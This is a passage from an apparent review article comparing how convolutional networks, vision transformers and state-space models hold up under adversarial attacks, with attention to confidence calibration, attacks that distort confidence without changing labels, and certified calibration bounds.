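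Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially, using a single-step attack at 4/255 to save time. Training settings that worked for one network often failed for the other. Strong augmentation combined with attacks left DeiT-S with only about 4% robust accuracy, until they introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. The ResNet's training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser that transformers normally use, and became unstable with strong augmentation. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU units with GELU, the smooth activation function that DeiT-S uses, helped.

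| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ReLU | convolutional | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | convolutional | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S, GELU | transformer | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S, GELU | convolutional | 59.9% | 31.9% | – |

With GELU, the ResNet matched DeiT-S almost exactly. Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can be as robust as transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipe. But an activation function is a layer of the network, so in the usual sense of the words they changed the architecture and left the recipe alone. Their result is good evidence that attention isn't needed for robust accuracy. It is also evidence that a smaller architectural choice matters, since GELU added 9 points under AutoAttack. (In the ResNet-18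 experiments of Yu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the same change added only 0.3 points, so the benefit depends on the rest of the setup.)

The final recipes weren't equal either, because the ResNet used a different optimiser from DeiT-S and no strong augmentation. The only comparison under the same recipe is between the second and fourth rows of the table, where the ResNet is ahead by 8 points under PGD. That gap is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the recipe was designed for convolutional networks.

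Training mattered more in a test with visible patches, where the transformer's apparent advantage came from its data augmentation. The attacker covered up to a tenth of the image with textured squares. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet kept 19.7%. When Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, its accuracy rose to 49.1%.

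However, DeiT-S remained more accurate than the ResNet on unusual images that nobody had attacked. On photographs with altered textures, DeiT-S reached 13.0% accuracy, compared with 10.8% for the ResNet under the best training recipe Bai and colleagues found for it. DeiT-S also made fewer errors on corrupted images. A ResNet trained to imitate DeiT-S was still less accurate, and a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet kept most of its advantage. The largest gap was on ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S scored 12.2% and the ResNet 6.3%, but that test disadvantages ResNets because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. Architecture thus seems to affect accuracy on naturally unusual images more than accuracy under small perturbations. Bai and colleagues didn't measure confidence in either case.

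### One recipe for twenty architectures

Using the same recipe for every network doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, as a recent study of adversarial training illustrates. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, train networks on perturbations that change the whole set of output probabilities as much as possible. For a small perturbation δ, that change is approximately

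½ · δᵀF(x)δ,

where the matrix F(x) comes from the gradients of the log-probabilities. Their method finds the direction in which this expression grows fastest and moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to its sign.

On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, reached 69.8% accuracy with this method under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Every training method Wei and colleagues tried did markedly worse on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Two older methods that gave 61% and 63% on DenseNet-121 gave 52% and 49% on the transformer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the transformer had too little data, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. They also found that the size of its gradients varied more from batch to batch, by 35% of the average, compared with 27% for DenseNet-121 and 25% for a ResNet-18. Noisy gradients make it harder to find the worst perturbations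 during training. They may also weaken a gradient attack used for testing, which would make a transformer look more robust than it is.

*Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison under a shared recipe. It covers 20 architectures, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with the same augmentation, optimiser, batch size and number of epochs. Liu and colleagues then tested the trained networks with L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the L1 budget of 40 would let an attacker switch 40 of an image's 3,072 colour values from zero to full brightness. The last column of the table gives the share of images that withstood every attack.

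| Network | Clean | L∞, AutoAttack | L2, PGD | L1, PGD | All attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| ViT (transformer) | 78.76% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| Swin (transformer) | 80.44% | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| WideResNet (convolutional) | 89.54% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
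| ResNet (convolutional) | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| CvT (transformer with convolutions) | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |

ResNets did best against the kind of attack they had trained on, but the ranking almost reversed when the norm changed, and PVTv2 was three times as accurate as the ResNet under the L1 attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalise better to unfamiliar attacks and that convolutional networks overfit to the attack used in training. The pattern also appeared in three pairs of networks with similar numbers of parameters.

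However, a network's family doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. VGG, a convolutional design from 2014, did about as well as Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. CvT came last in every test except the L∞ one. The training recipe also suited some networks much better than others. With ordinary training, the ResNet reached 95.6% clean accuracy and PVTv2 only 88.3%, so part of the ranking may reflect how well each network had learned the task.

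Liu and colleagues explain the result by weight sparsity, meaning that most weights are close to zero. They start from a bound on how strongly a linear classifier can overfit in adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training, the bound grows by

ε · Θ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n,

where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training images and Θ is a limit on the weights in the Lp norm. With p = 2 and 3,072 inputs, the factor d^(1 − 1/p) is about 55, and with p = 1 it is 1. The smaller factor is no help if the weights are all of similar size, because their L1 norm is then about 55 times their L2 norm. It helps only if most of them are near zero, as Liu and colleagues found in PVTv2 and another of the best networks. The theorem covers linear classifiers, so for deep networks this is a plausible explanation and no more. It also concerns accuracy, and they report no confidences.

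### Each network at its best

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) criticise Bai and colleagues for trimming the transformer's recipe to match the ResNet's, since DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs and performs better with its full recipe. They instead compare published networks, each trained with its own recipe. All were pre-trained on the same large dataset, ImageNet-21k, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The comparison includes ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no attention.

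The table gives ECE on ordinary ImageNet images, on a newer test set collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2), and on sketches. The last column gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) on the ordinary images. PRR measures how well low confidence identifies errors. It is 100% if every error has lower confidence than every correct prediction, 0% if confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, and negative if errors tend to have higher confidence than correct predictions. The usual form of PRR equals 2 · AUROC − 1.

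| Network | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ImageNet-V2 | ECE, sketches | PRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03% | 3.49% | 8.49% | 24.87% | 68.4% |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16% | 9.38% | 15.75% | 31.45% | 67.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.53% | 2.87% | 2.91% | 8.85% | 73.4% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.58% | 2.38% | 4.00% | 11.16% | 74.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01% | 1.40% | 4.71% | 13.02% | 74.2% |
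| ViT-L/16 | 84.38% | 1.81% | 5.34% | 10.67% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | 84.71% | 8.40% | 4.92% | 7.75% | 72.0% |
| Swin-L | 85.83% | 5.50% | 3.03% | 8.72% | 72.9% |

Pinto and colleagues find that neither convolutional networks nor transformers are clearly better calibrated. The original vision transformers were best calibrated on ordinary images, ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-V2 and Swin-B on sketches. On ordinary images, Swin-B's expected calibration error was six times that of ViT-B/16, although both are transformers, and ConvNeXt's fell between them. Swin-B was better calibrated on sketches than on ordinary images, which suggests that it was underconfident on ordinary images. Harder images would then lower its accuracy towards its confidence. Fitting a temperature would correct much of this underconfidence, so Swin-B's high error on ordinary images may have little to do with its architecture.

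Image preprocessing can also change the results. In an appendix, Pinto and colleagues repeated the measurements with a different preprocessing pipeline. BiT-R50x1's accuracy rose from 74.03% to 80.05%, and its ECE fell from 3.49% to 1.58%, close to the figure for ViT-B/16 in the table. The ECE of four larger BiT networks also fell by half or more. A researcher who used the same preprocessing for every network might therefore mistake the effect of a poor preprocessing choice for a flaw in the architecture.

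Some of Pinto and colleagues' PRR figures on unusual images are hard to believe. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, Swin-B had an ECE of only 2.18% but a PRR of −33%. With an ECE that low, the more confident predictions must be right more often, unless nearly all the confidences are about the same. On ImageNet-A, BiT-R152x4 had a PRR of 92%, far above its 67% on ordinary images. A mistake in the calculation seems the more likely explanation, though Pinto and colleagues take the negative values as a warning that good calibration can hide confident errors, which is possible in general.

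They also tested the idea that attention makes transformers rely on more meaningful features because it can connect distant parts of an image. They joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph so that either half was enough to determine the label, and fine-tuned each network on these images. Both families learned to use the digit, which was the easier half, and ignored the photograph. Accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% when they randomised the photograph, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when they randomised the digit.

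Pinto and colleagues show that a hospital choosing among the best published networks shouldn't choose by architecture family. But their comparison can't separate the effect of layers from that of training recipes. They also tested only natural changes in the images, so their results don't show how confident these networks would be under attack. Bai and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of attention, but they used networks weaker than anyone would use in practice.

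### Confidence in more recent comparisons

In *Natural Jammers* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare the confidence of robust convolutional networks and transformers, though on clean images. They ran a standard network and an adversarially trained one of the same architecture on ImageNet and collected the images that only one of the two classified correctly. The table gives average confidences for networks trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 1/255.

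| Architecture | Standard network, wrong | Robust network, right on the same images | Standard network, right | Robust network, wrong on the same images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.643 | 0.382 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.698 | 0.445 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.504 | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.584 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.447 | 0.670 | 0.591 | 0.541 |

On images that only the robust network classified correctly, the standard convolutional networks were slightly more confident in their errors than the robust ones were in their correct answers. Among the transformers, the robust networks were much more confident in their correct answers than the standard ones were in their errors. The robust transformers were also more confident in their errors (0.54 to 0.58) than the robust convolutional networks were in theirs (0.38 to 0.45).

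Architecture may not explain this difference, for two reasons. First, the standard ResNet-50 and the standard ViT-B/16 had almost identical confidences, so the gap appeared only with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues note that the recipes for the robust transformers and convolutional networks differed, so the effect of the layers can't be separated from that of the recipe. Second, the robust transformers were also more confident when right. Their average confidence was 0.12 to 0.13 higher on the images they got right than on those they got wrong, compared with about 0.10 higher for the robust convolutional networks. Most of the difference between the families could therefore be a general difference in confidence, which temperature scaling would remove.

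The images that only the robust network classified correctly also differed between architectures. Any two architectures shared less than about 15% of them, whereas changing only the training budget within one architecture left an overlap of 40% to 47%. This is consistent with architecture influencing which images a network gets wrong. But the comparison exaggerates the effect because Zhang and colleagues always used the same standard network within an architecture. Two copies of one architecture trained from different random starting points would be a better baseline.

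Adversarial training may affect calibration on clean inputs differently in different architecture families. Hesse and colleagues found that it tended to raise calibration error across their wider set of models, whereas Grabinski and colleagues had reported an improvement in ResNets. But that improvement depends largely on an implausible expected calibration error of 0.67 for normally trained networks, so the two studies may not disagree.

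Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that perturbations of only 1/255 could make CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, more certain than it was on the clean images. This happened on several datasets, and fine-tuning the image encoder with a new loss corrected it. They tested only CLIP, so the results can't show whether other kinds of network would do the same.

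Studies disagree about whether CLIP is well calibrated even on ordinary images. Minderer and colleagues considered it well calibrated for its accuracy, but *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites later work that found it miscalibrated when it classifies images without task-specific training. CLIP's confidence depends on the list of class descriptions the user supplies, which could explain some of the disagreement.

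State-space models, a newer alternative to both families, read the patches of an image in sequence and update a running summary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) found that two of them, VMamba and MambaVision, withstood standard attacks better than ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. The ranking again depended on the attack, with ViT the most robust when the attacker could change only fine detail and the least robust when the attacker could change only coarse patterns. According to *Mamba in Vision* (2024), a survey, VMamba's advantage over transformers is greatest in small models, and its robustness declines as it grows. These results measure accuracy, not how confident the models were in their errors.

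Two studies of uncertainty under attack include transformers but don't isolate the effect of architecture. *CalCErt* tests its calibration bounds on three sizes of vision transformer and 11 medical image datasets, so it compares only sizes of one architecture. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* measures how many labels a network must list to include the right one with a chosen probability. Adversarial training shortened these lists for both a ResNet and a vision transformer, so at least this benefit isn't specific to one architecture.

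In *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), the transformer ViT-B/16 was easier to fool with unrecognisable images than the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The attack starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random level, and keeps each change that raises the network's confidence in a target class. ViT-B/16 reached a median confidence of 95% after 13,700 attempts, sooner than the other two networks. After 50,000 attempts, all three medians were above 96%, but the mean was 99% for ViT-B/16, 80% for ResNet-50 and 75% for AlexNet. In an older attack that evolves whole images, with fewer attempts, the medians were 95% for ViT-B/16, 29% for ResNet-50 and 26% for AlexNet.

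These large differences run counter to the early claims for transformers. But the study used published networks and doesn't report matching their training recipes. The number of attempts needed to reach 95% also depends on the size of a network's logits, so a fitted temperature could change it. The result is also about unrecognisable images, so it doesn't show that a transformer would be more confident than a ResNet about a slightly altered image of a panda.

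### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive comparison would measure how confidently networks misclassify adversarial images when the networks differ in architecture family and as little else as possible. It could use a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a vision transformer and a state-space model of similar size, all with the same activation function. ImageNet would be a better dataset than CIFAR-10, which may be too small for transformers. Every network should be trained on the same images at the same resolution, with preprocessing suited to that network.

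A single training recipe can suit one family better than the other, so a study should train each architecture with at least two recipes, one tuned for convolutional networks and one for transformers, with equal effort spent on tuning each. Suppose the average confidence in errors is 0.80 for the ResNet and 0.60 for the transformer with the first recipe, and the reverse with the second. A study that used only one recipe would report a gap of 0.20 and attribute it to architecture, although neither family is more overconfident on average. If the figures were instead 0.80 and 0.70 with the first recipe and 0.60 and 0.50 with the second, architecture would account for a difference of 0.10 under both recipes, and the recipe for a difference of 0.20 in both architectures. The study should also include two versions of every network, one with adversarial training and one without.

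Each combination needs several training runs from different random starting points. If the average confidence in errors has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, five runs per network are too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.03.

For every run, researchers should report results before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on held-out clean images. The attacker should be free to use a different temperature when searching for perturbations.

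Attacks with the same budget and number of steps can still differ in strength across architectures. If transformers have noisier gradients, for example, 100 steps may be enough for a ResNet but too few for a transformer. Researchers should therefore add steps and restarts for each network until its accuracy stops falling and its confidence in its errors stops rising, then check the result with an attack that doesn't use gradients. They should also use more than one norm, because the ranking of architectures can depend on the norm, and make sure every attack uses its whole budget.

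The main result would be the average confidence in errors at several perturbation budgets, together with robust accuracy and AUROC. Because networks fail on different images, the researchers should also compare confidence on the images that every network misclassifies. A gap between families that persists across both training recipes and after temperature scaling would suggest that architecture matters. If switching recipes changes confidence much more than switching families does, training matters more. Small differences throughout would suggest that confident errors have the same causes in both families, at least for attacks that aim to change labels. The experiment would have to be repeated for attacks aimed at confidence itself, which Obadinma and colleagues tried on a ResNet and a vision transformer.

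## Whether low confidence in errors survives stronger attacks

Most of the evidence that some networks make less confident errors comes from attacks designed to change the predicted label. These attacks often raise confidence in the wrong label, but only as a side effect. A network could make unconfident errors under PGD and very confident ones under an attack designed to maximize confidence. Standard adversarial training may have this weakness, since it made errors only slightly less confident when Stutz and colleagues searched for the most confident error on each SVHN image.

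### Attacks on confidence alone

Obadinma and colleagues study what they call calibration attacks, which perturb an image so that the network keeps its predicted label but reports misleading confidence in it. Accuracy doesn't change, so a user who monitors only accuracy would notice nothing. If k is the predicted label and pₖ its probability on the perturbed image, an underconfidence attack minimises

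pₖ − max over j ≠ k of pⱼ,

and an overconfidence attack minimises

1 − pₖ,

in both cases on the condition that k remains the predicted label. A maximum-miscalibration attack lowers confidence on images that the network classifies correctly and raises it on images that it gets wrong, so the attacker has to know the true labels. A random-confidence attack picks a target confidence for each image at random.

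The black-box version adapts Square Attack. It keeps a new square only if the objective improves and the label stays the same, and omits the initial stripes because they tend to change labels. The white-box version uses PGD, but full steps would change the label too often, so Obadinma and colleagues randomly discard some of each step's changes (95% in the underconfidence attack).

For a network with K classes and accuracy q, the worst ECE that such an attack can cause is 1 − q/K. Recall that ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome. A correct prediction has an outcome of 1 and a confidence of at least 1/K, so its distance is at most 1 − 1/K. A wrong prediction has an outcome of 0, so its distance is at most 1. Therefore

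ECE ≤ q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K.

The attack reaches this limit if every correct prediction has the lowest possible confidence and every wrong one has 100%. For a network with 100 classes and 88.1% accuracy, the limit is 0.991. Raising every confidence to 100% gives a much lower ECE, equal to the error rate, 1 − q, which is 0.119 for the same network.

### A ResNet and a vision transformer under attack

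Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on 500 CIFAR-100 test images, using the black-box version of their attack with up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The ResNet's accuracy was 88.1% and the ViT's was 93.5%. The number of queries is how many times the attack had to run the network.

| Attack | ResNet: median queries | ResNet: ECE | ResNet: mean confidence | ViT: median queries | ViT: ECE | ViT: mean confidence |
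| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.052 | 0.916 | – | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 43 | 0.540 | 0.465 | 62 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 1 | 0.124 | 0.996 | 510 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 42 | 0.606 | 0.502 | 63 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 43 | 0.558 | 0.514 | 70 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

The maximum-miscalibration attack raised ECE roughly tenfold in both networks without changing any label. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the theoretical limit to the limited number of steps. The underconfidence objective is probably another reason, because it reaches its minimum when two classes tie, even at 50% each, and does not push the search to spread the probability over the other 98 classes.

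ECE is a poor measure of the harm from the overconfidence attack. The transformer's ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.043 because its average confidence had been below its accuracy, so raising every confidence brought the two closer. But the attack also raised confidence in wrong predictions, and a user who trusts anything above 95% would probably have accepted more of them.

Overconfidence attacks can also be harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense separated images altered by the ordinary Square Attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00. Against the overconfidence version, its AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance. Against the white-box overconfidence attack, it was still 0.94.

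### Is the difference due to architecture?

The gap between 1 query and 510 is limited evidence that the transformer resists overconfidence attacks. The search stops as soon as confidence passes 0.99, so a median of 1 means that at least half of the attacks counted ended at the first check. The network was probably almost that confident on most of those images before the attack. The gap also disappeared on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, where the median was 1 for both networks, and nearly disappeared on German traffic signs, where it was 1 for the ResNet and about 4 for the transformer.

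Obadinma and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they tried to change the network's confidence by ten percentage points, using only CIFAR-100 images on which it started within one point of 80% or 90%. The last column of the table gives the change in the logit gap that each move would require if there were only two classes.

| Change in confidence | ResNet: mean queries | ViT: mean queries | Change in logit gap |
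| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 9.8 | 55.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 36.5 | 883.7 | 2.40 |

The transformer needed more queries in every row, especially to raise confidence. The figure of 883.7 is less reliable than it looks, because the median was also exactly 883.7, which suggests that the figure covers only the very few attacks that reached the target. However, the transformer's average confidence ended at 0.971 in this test and the ResNet's at 0.990, so the direction of the difference is probably real.

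Obadinma and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Part of this difference comes from the softmax function. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 takes three times as large a change in the logit gap as moving from 0.90 to 0.80, so it should take more queries even if the logits are equally easy to move in both directions.

The scale of the logits may also explain part of the difference between the two networks. The transformer was underconfident on clean images and the ResNet slightly overconfident, so calibrating both would raise the transformer's confidences and lower the ResNet's. When Obadinma and colleagues repeated the maximum-miscalibration attack after temperature scaling, the ResNet's ECE was 0.643 and the transformer's was 0.568. Without scaling, the transformer's ECE under attack had been slightly higher than the ResNet's. The order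 also reversed on Caltech-101, but on traffic signs the transformer's ECE remained higher, at 0.463 against 0.396.

The ResNet was also pretrained on the standard ImageNet set of about 1.3 million images, and the transformer on the much larger ImageNet-21k. Network size had no consistent effect on ECE. Under the maximum-miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, ECE was 0.531 for ResNet-18, 0.606 for ResNet-50 and 0.539 for ResNet-152, while it was 0.616 for the base transformer and 0.531 for the large one. The range among the ResNets is much wider than the difference of 0.010 between ResNet-50 and the base transformer. Within each family, attacking larger networks took more queries.

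The two architectures share some of the vulnerability. When Obadinma and colleagues used PGD to lower the transformer's confidence and then gave the perturbed images to the ResNet, the ResNet's average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.729. Its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.196, much less than under a direct attack.

### Adversarially trained networks under the same attacks

Adversarial training made a much larger difference than architecture in these tests. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) ran white-box attacks on the confidence of ResNets, some trained ordinarily and some adversarially. Their attacks also keep the predicted label, and they raise or lower the cross-entropy loss on either the predicted label or the true one. Raising the loss on the true label resembles the maximum-miscalibration attack. It lowers confidence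 in correct predictions, and in wrong ones it shifts probability away from the true label, usually in part to the predicted label.

The table gives the ECE, with equal numbers of images in each bin, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 2/255.

| Network | No attack | Raise loss on true label | Lower all confidences | Raise all confidences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
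| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.06% | 18.79% | 11.87% | 5.19% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.69% | 23.51% | 25.59% | 11.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 3.70% | 47.23% | 25.17% | 23.72% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.03% | 11.62% | 13.54% | 0.91% |

The last column is the most relevant to confident errors. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet images, and ECE equals the error rate when every confidence is 100%. An ECE of 23.72% therefore suggests that the attack made the network almost certain of nearly all its predictions, including the wrong ones. The same attack improved the calibration of the adversarially trained networks, which means they had been underconfident. If they were underconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence rose by only about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet.

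Low confidence therefore largely survived an attack designed to raise it. On CIFAR-10, though, the adversarially trained network had a higher worst ECE than the ordinary one, 25.59% against 18.79%, because its ECE was already 20.69% before the attack. Emde and colleagues also average over right and wrong predictions, so their figures don't isolate the confidence of errors.

Obadinma and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. They tested three adversarially trained WideResNets from RobustBench with the maximum-miscalibration attack, which raised their ECE from 0.137 to 0.248, from 0.190 to 0.209 and from 0.185 to 0.214. An ordinary ResNet-50's ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.606. However, the WideResNets classified only 62% to 69% of clean images correctly, compared with 88% for the ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 given milder adversarial training was 79% accurate on clean images but less protected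 than the WideResNets, with an ECE of 0.431 under attack.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, had the lowest ECE of the defences in most of these experiments. It moves all confidences into the top three or four of 15 bins, so none is below about 0.73. In the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE under attack to 0.218 without affecting accuracy. But it works mostly because a label-preserving attack can't reduce accuracy. If a network is right 88% of the time, reporting confidences between 80% and 100% for every image keeps ECE low, even if the wrong predictions still have the highest confidences. Compression scaling could also do harm under an ordinary attack by raising low confidence in wrong labels.

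### Extreme confidence can make a network look robust

Another defence in the same tests slightly alters the network's outputs to send a black-box search in the wrong direction. It kept the ResNet-50's ECE under attack at 0.225, almost as low as compression scaling did. This shows only that the attack had trouble finding harmful perturbations, not that they are rare.

Very high or very low confidence can also weaken attacks by accident. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* demonstrates this with text classifiers, mainly using DeBERTa, a transformer, to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The attacks substitute words or introduce misspellings, choosing each change by its effect on the network's probabilities. These effects are tiny if the predicted class's probability is always close to 100%, or close to 50% with two classes. With two classes,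 changing the temperature would not reorder the candidate changes in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably causes much of the attacks' difficulty.

The table gives accuracy under a misspelling attack. The classifiers in the second and third rows differ from the original only in temperature, so they assign the same labels as the original. In the last two columns, the attacker uses the remedy described earlier and searches with a separate temperature.

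| Classifier | Mean confidence, clean text | Accuracy under attack | Attacker fits temperature to clean data | Attacker picks the most damaging temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.1% | 20.1% | – | – |
| Very low temperature | 99.98% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| Very high temperature | 50.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| A form of adversarial training | 99.97% | 66.7% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

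Lowering the temperature more than tripled a classifier's apparent robustness, although the classifier was exactly as easy to fool as before. Fitting a temperature on clean validation data revealed the false gain in the overconfident versions. It barely helped with the underconfident version, for which the attacker had to search for the temperature that minimised accuracy under attack.

The last row is more worrying because that classifier's overconfidence was unintentional. Its training method rescaled the gradients to a fixed length, and further tests traced the extreme confidence to this step. An ordinary classifier trained with the same rescaling also appeared robust, with 59.1% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy fell to 21.1% after recalibration. A researcher comparing these methods without recalibration could easily have credited the adversarial training with a large gain.

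Temperature can also produce a real gain in robustness if it changes what the network learns. Training a classifier at temperature 200 encourages larger gaps between its logits. After recalibration, its accuracy under the misspelling attack was 35.2%, compared with 21.1% for the same kind of classifier trained at temperature 1. It lost only one point of accuracy on clean text.

These results are for text, where an attacker can't adjust the input by small amounts, but image networks have the same weakness when confidence is extreme. A design that keeps confidence very low could seem to resist attacks only because its confidence is low.

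### Guarantees on calibration

A guarantee would settle the question for every attack within a budget. Emde and colleagues build theirs on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image (100,000 in their experiments) and combines the results. A small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so they can calculate an L2 radius within which the combined label can't change, along with a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its confidence. The calculation relies on random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

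These limits give an exact formula for the worst Brier score. The score is worst when the attacker lowers confidence to l for every correct prediction and raises it to u for every wrong one. It is then an average over all predictions, in which each correct one contributes (1 − l)² and each wrong one contributes u². For example, a correct prediction whose confidence can range from 0.6 to 0.9 contributes 0.16, and a wrong one whose confidence can range from 0.3 to 0.7 contributes 0.49.

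The worst ECE is harder to calculate, because the attacker can also move images between bins to stop opposite errors from cancelling. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the most damaging combination of bins and confidences. They call the result an approximate certified calibration error because the search can miss the true maximum. The reasoning behind 1 − q/K also gives a cruder but guaranteed limit. ECE can't exceed the average over all predictions, counting 1 − l for each correct one and u for each wrong one. In the example with two predictions, this limit is (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55.

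The table gives results for smoothed, adversarially trained ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. The last column is for networks that Emde and colleagues trained further on perturbations chosen to worsen ECE.

| Radius (L2) | Certified accuracy | Certified ECE | Certified ECE after further training |
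| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The figures are useful only for very small perturbations. A change of 8/255 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.7, beyond the largest radius in the table. A radius of 0.05 corresponds to changing each value by only about a quarter of one step. The certified ECE also covers only predictions that provably can't change, so it doesn't limit confidence in errors that an attacker creates by changing the prediction. The further training helped at larger radii but made a difference of only 1 to 2 percentage points on ImageNet.

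*CalCErt*, from October 2026, needs no smoothing or special training and gives a separate limit for each bin of confidences:

gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L · R

Here m is the number of images in the bin, α is the accepted chance of a sampling error (0.05), R is the L2 radius, and L is the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin. For a bin with a clean gap of 0.05, 100 images, a slope of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the limit is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.1 ≈ 0.29. The formula leaves out images so close to the edge of a bin that an attack could move them into another.

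The limit isn't guaranteed, because L is the slope at the original image and the confidence may change faster nearby. The formula also doesn't account for the accuracy lost when labels change within a bin, which can happen below 50% confidence. An image whose confidence stays above 50% keeps its label, because the label can only change through a tie, where no class has more than 50%.

In tests on eight sets of medical images with a radius of 0.1, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins for three sizes of vision transformer. For the two smaller transformers, it differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, which makes it very loose for a quantity that can't exceed 1. For a ResNet-18, the limit held in 95% to 99% of bins but was looser still, differing by 0.44 to 0.59 on average. On three other datasets, where the test images differed from the calibration images, it held in only 23%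 to 57% of bins for the ResNet. The looser limits could reflect steeper slopes in the ResNet, but they don't show that its calibration was worse under attack.

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of every label whose probability is above a threshold. It sets the threshold on held-out calibration images so that the list contains the true label for, say, 90% of them. The list will then contain the true label for 90% of new images on average, provided that they come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Attacked images don't come from that distribution. If the threshold is 5% and an attack on an image of a panda reduces the probability of "panda" to 0.1%, the list will omit the true label.

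*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025) restores much of the guarantee by also attacking the calibration images, which lowers the threshold and lengthens the lists. If the calibration and test images undergo the same attack at the same budget, the original guarantee holds again. The real budget is usually unknown, so the paper aims to keep the share of lists that contain the true label between 88% and 92% over a range of budgets. The experiments achieved this for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with calibration budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and test budgets a few steps above and below them.

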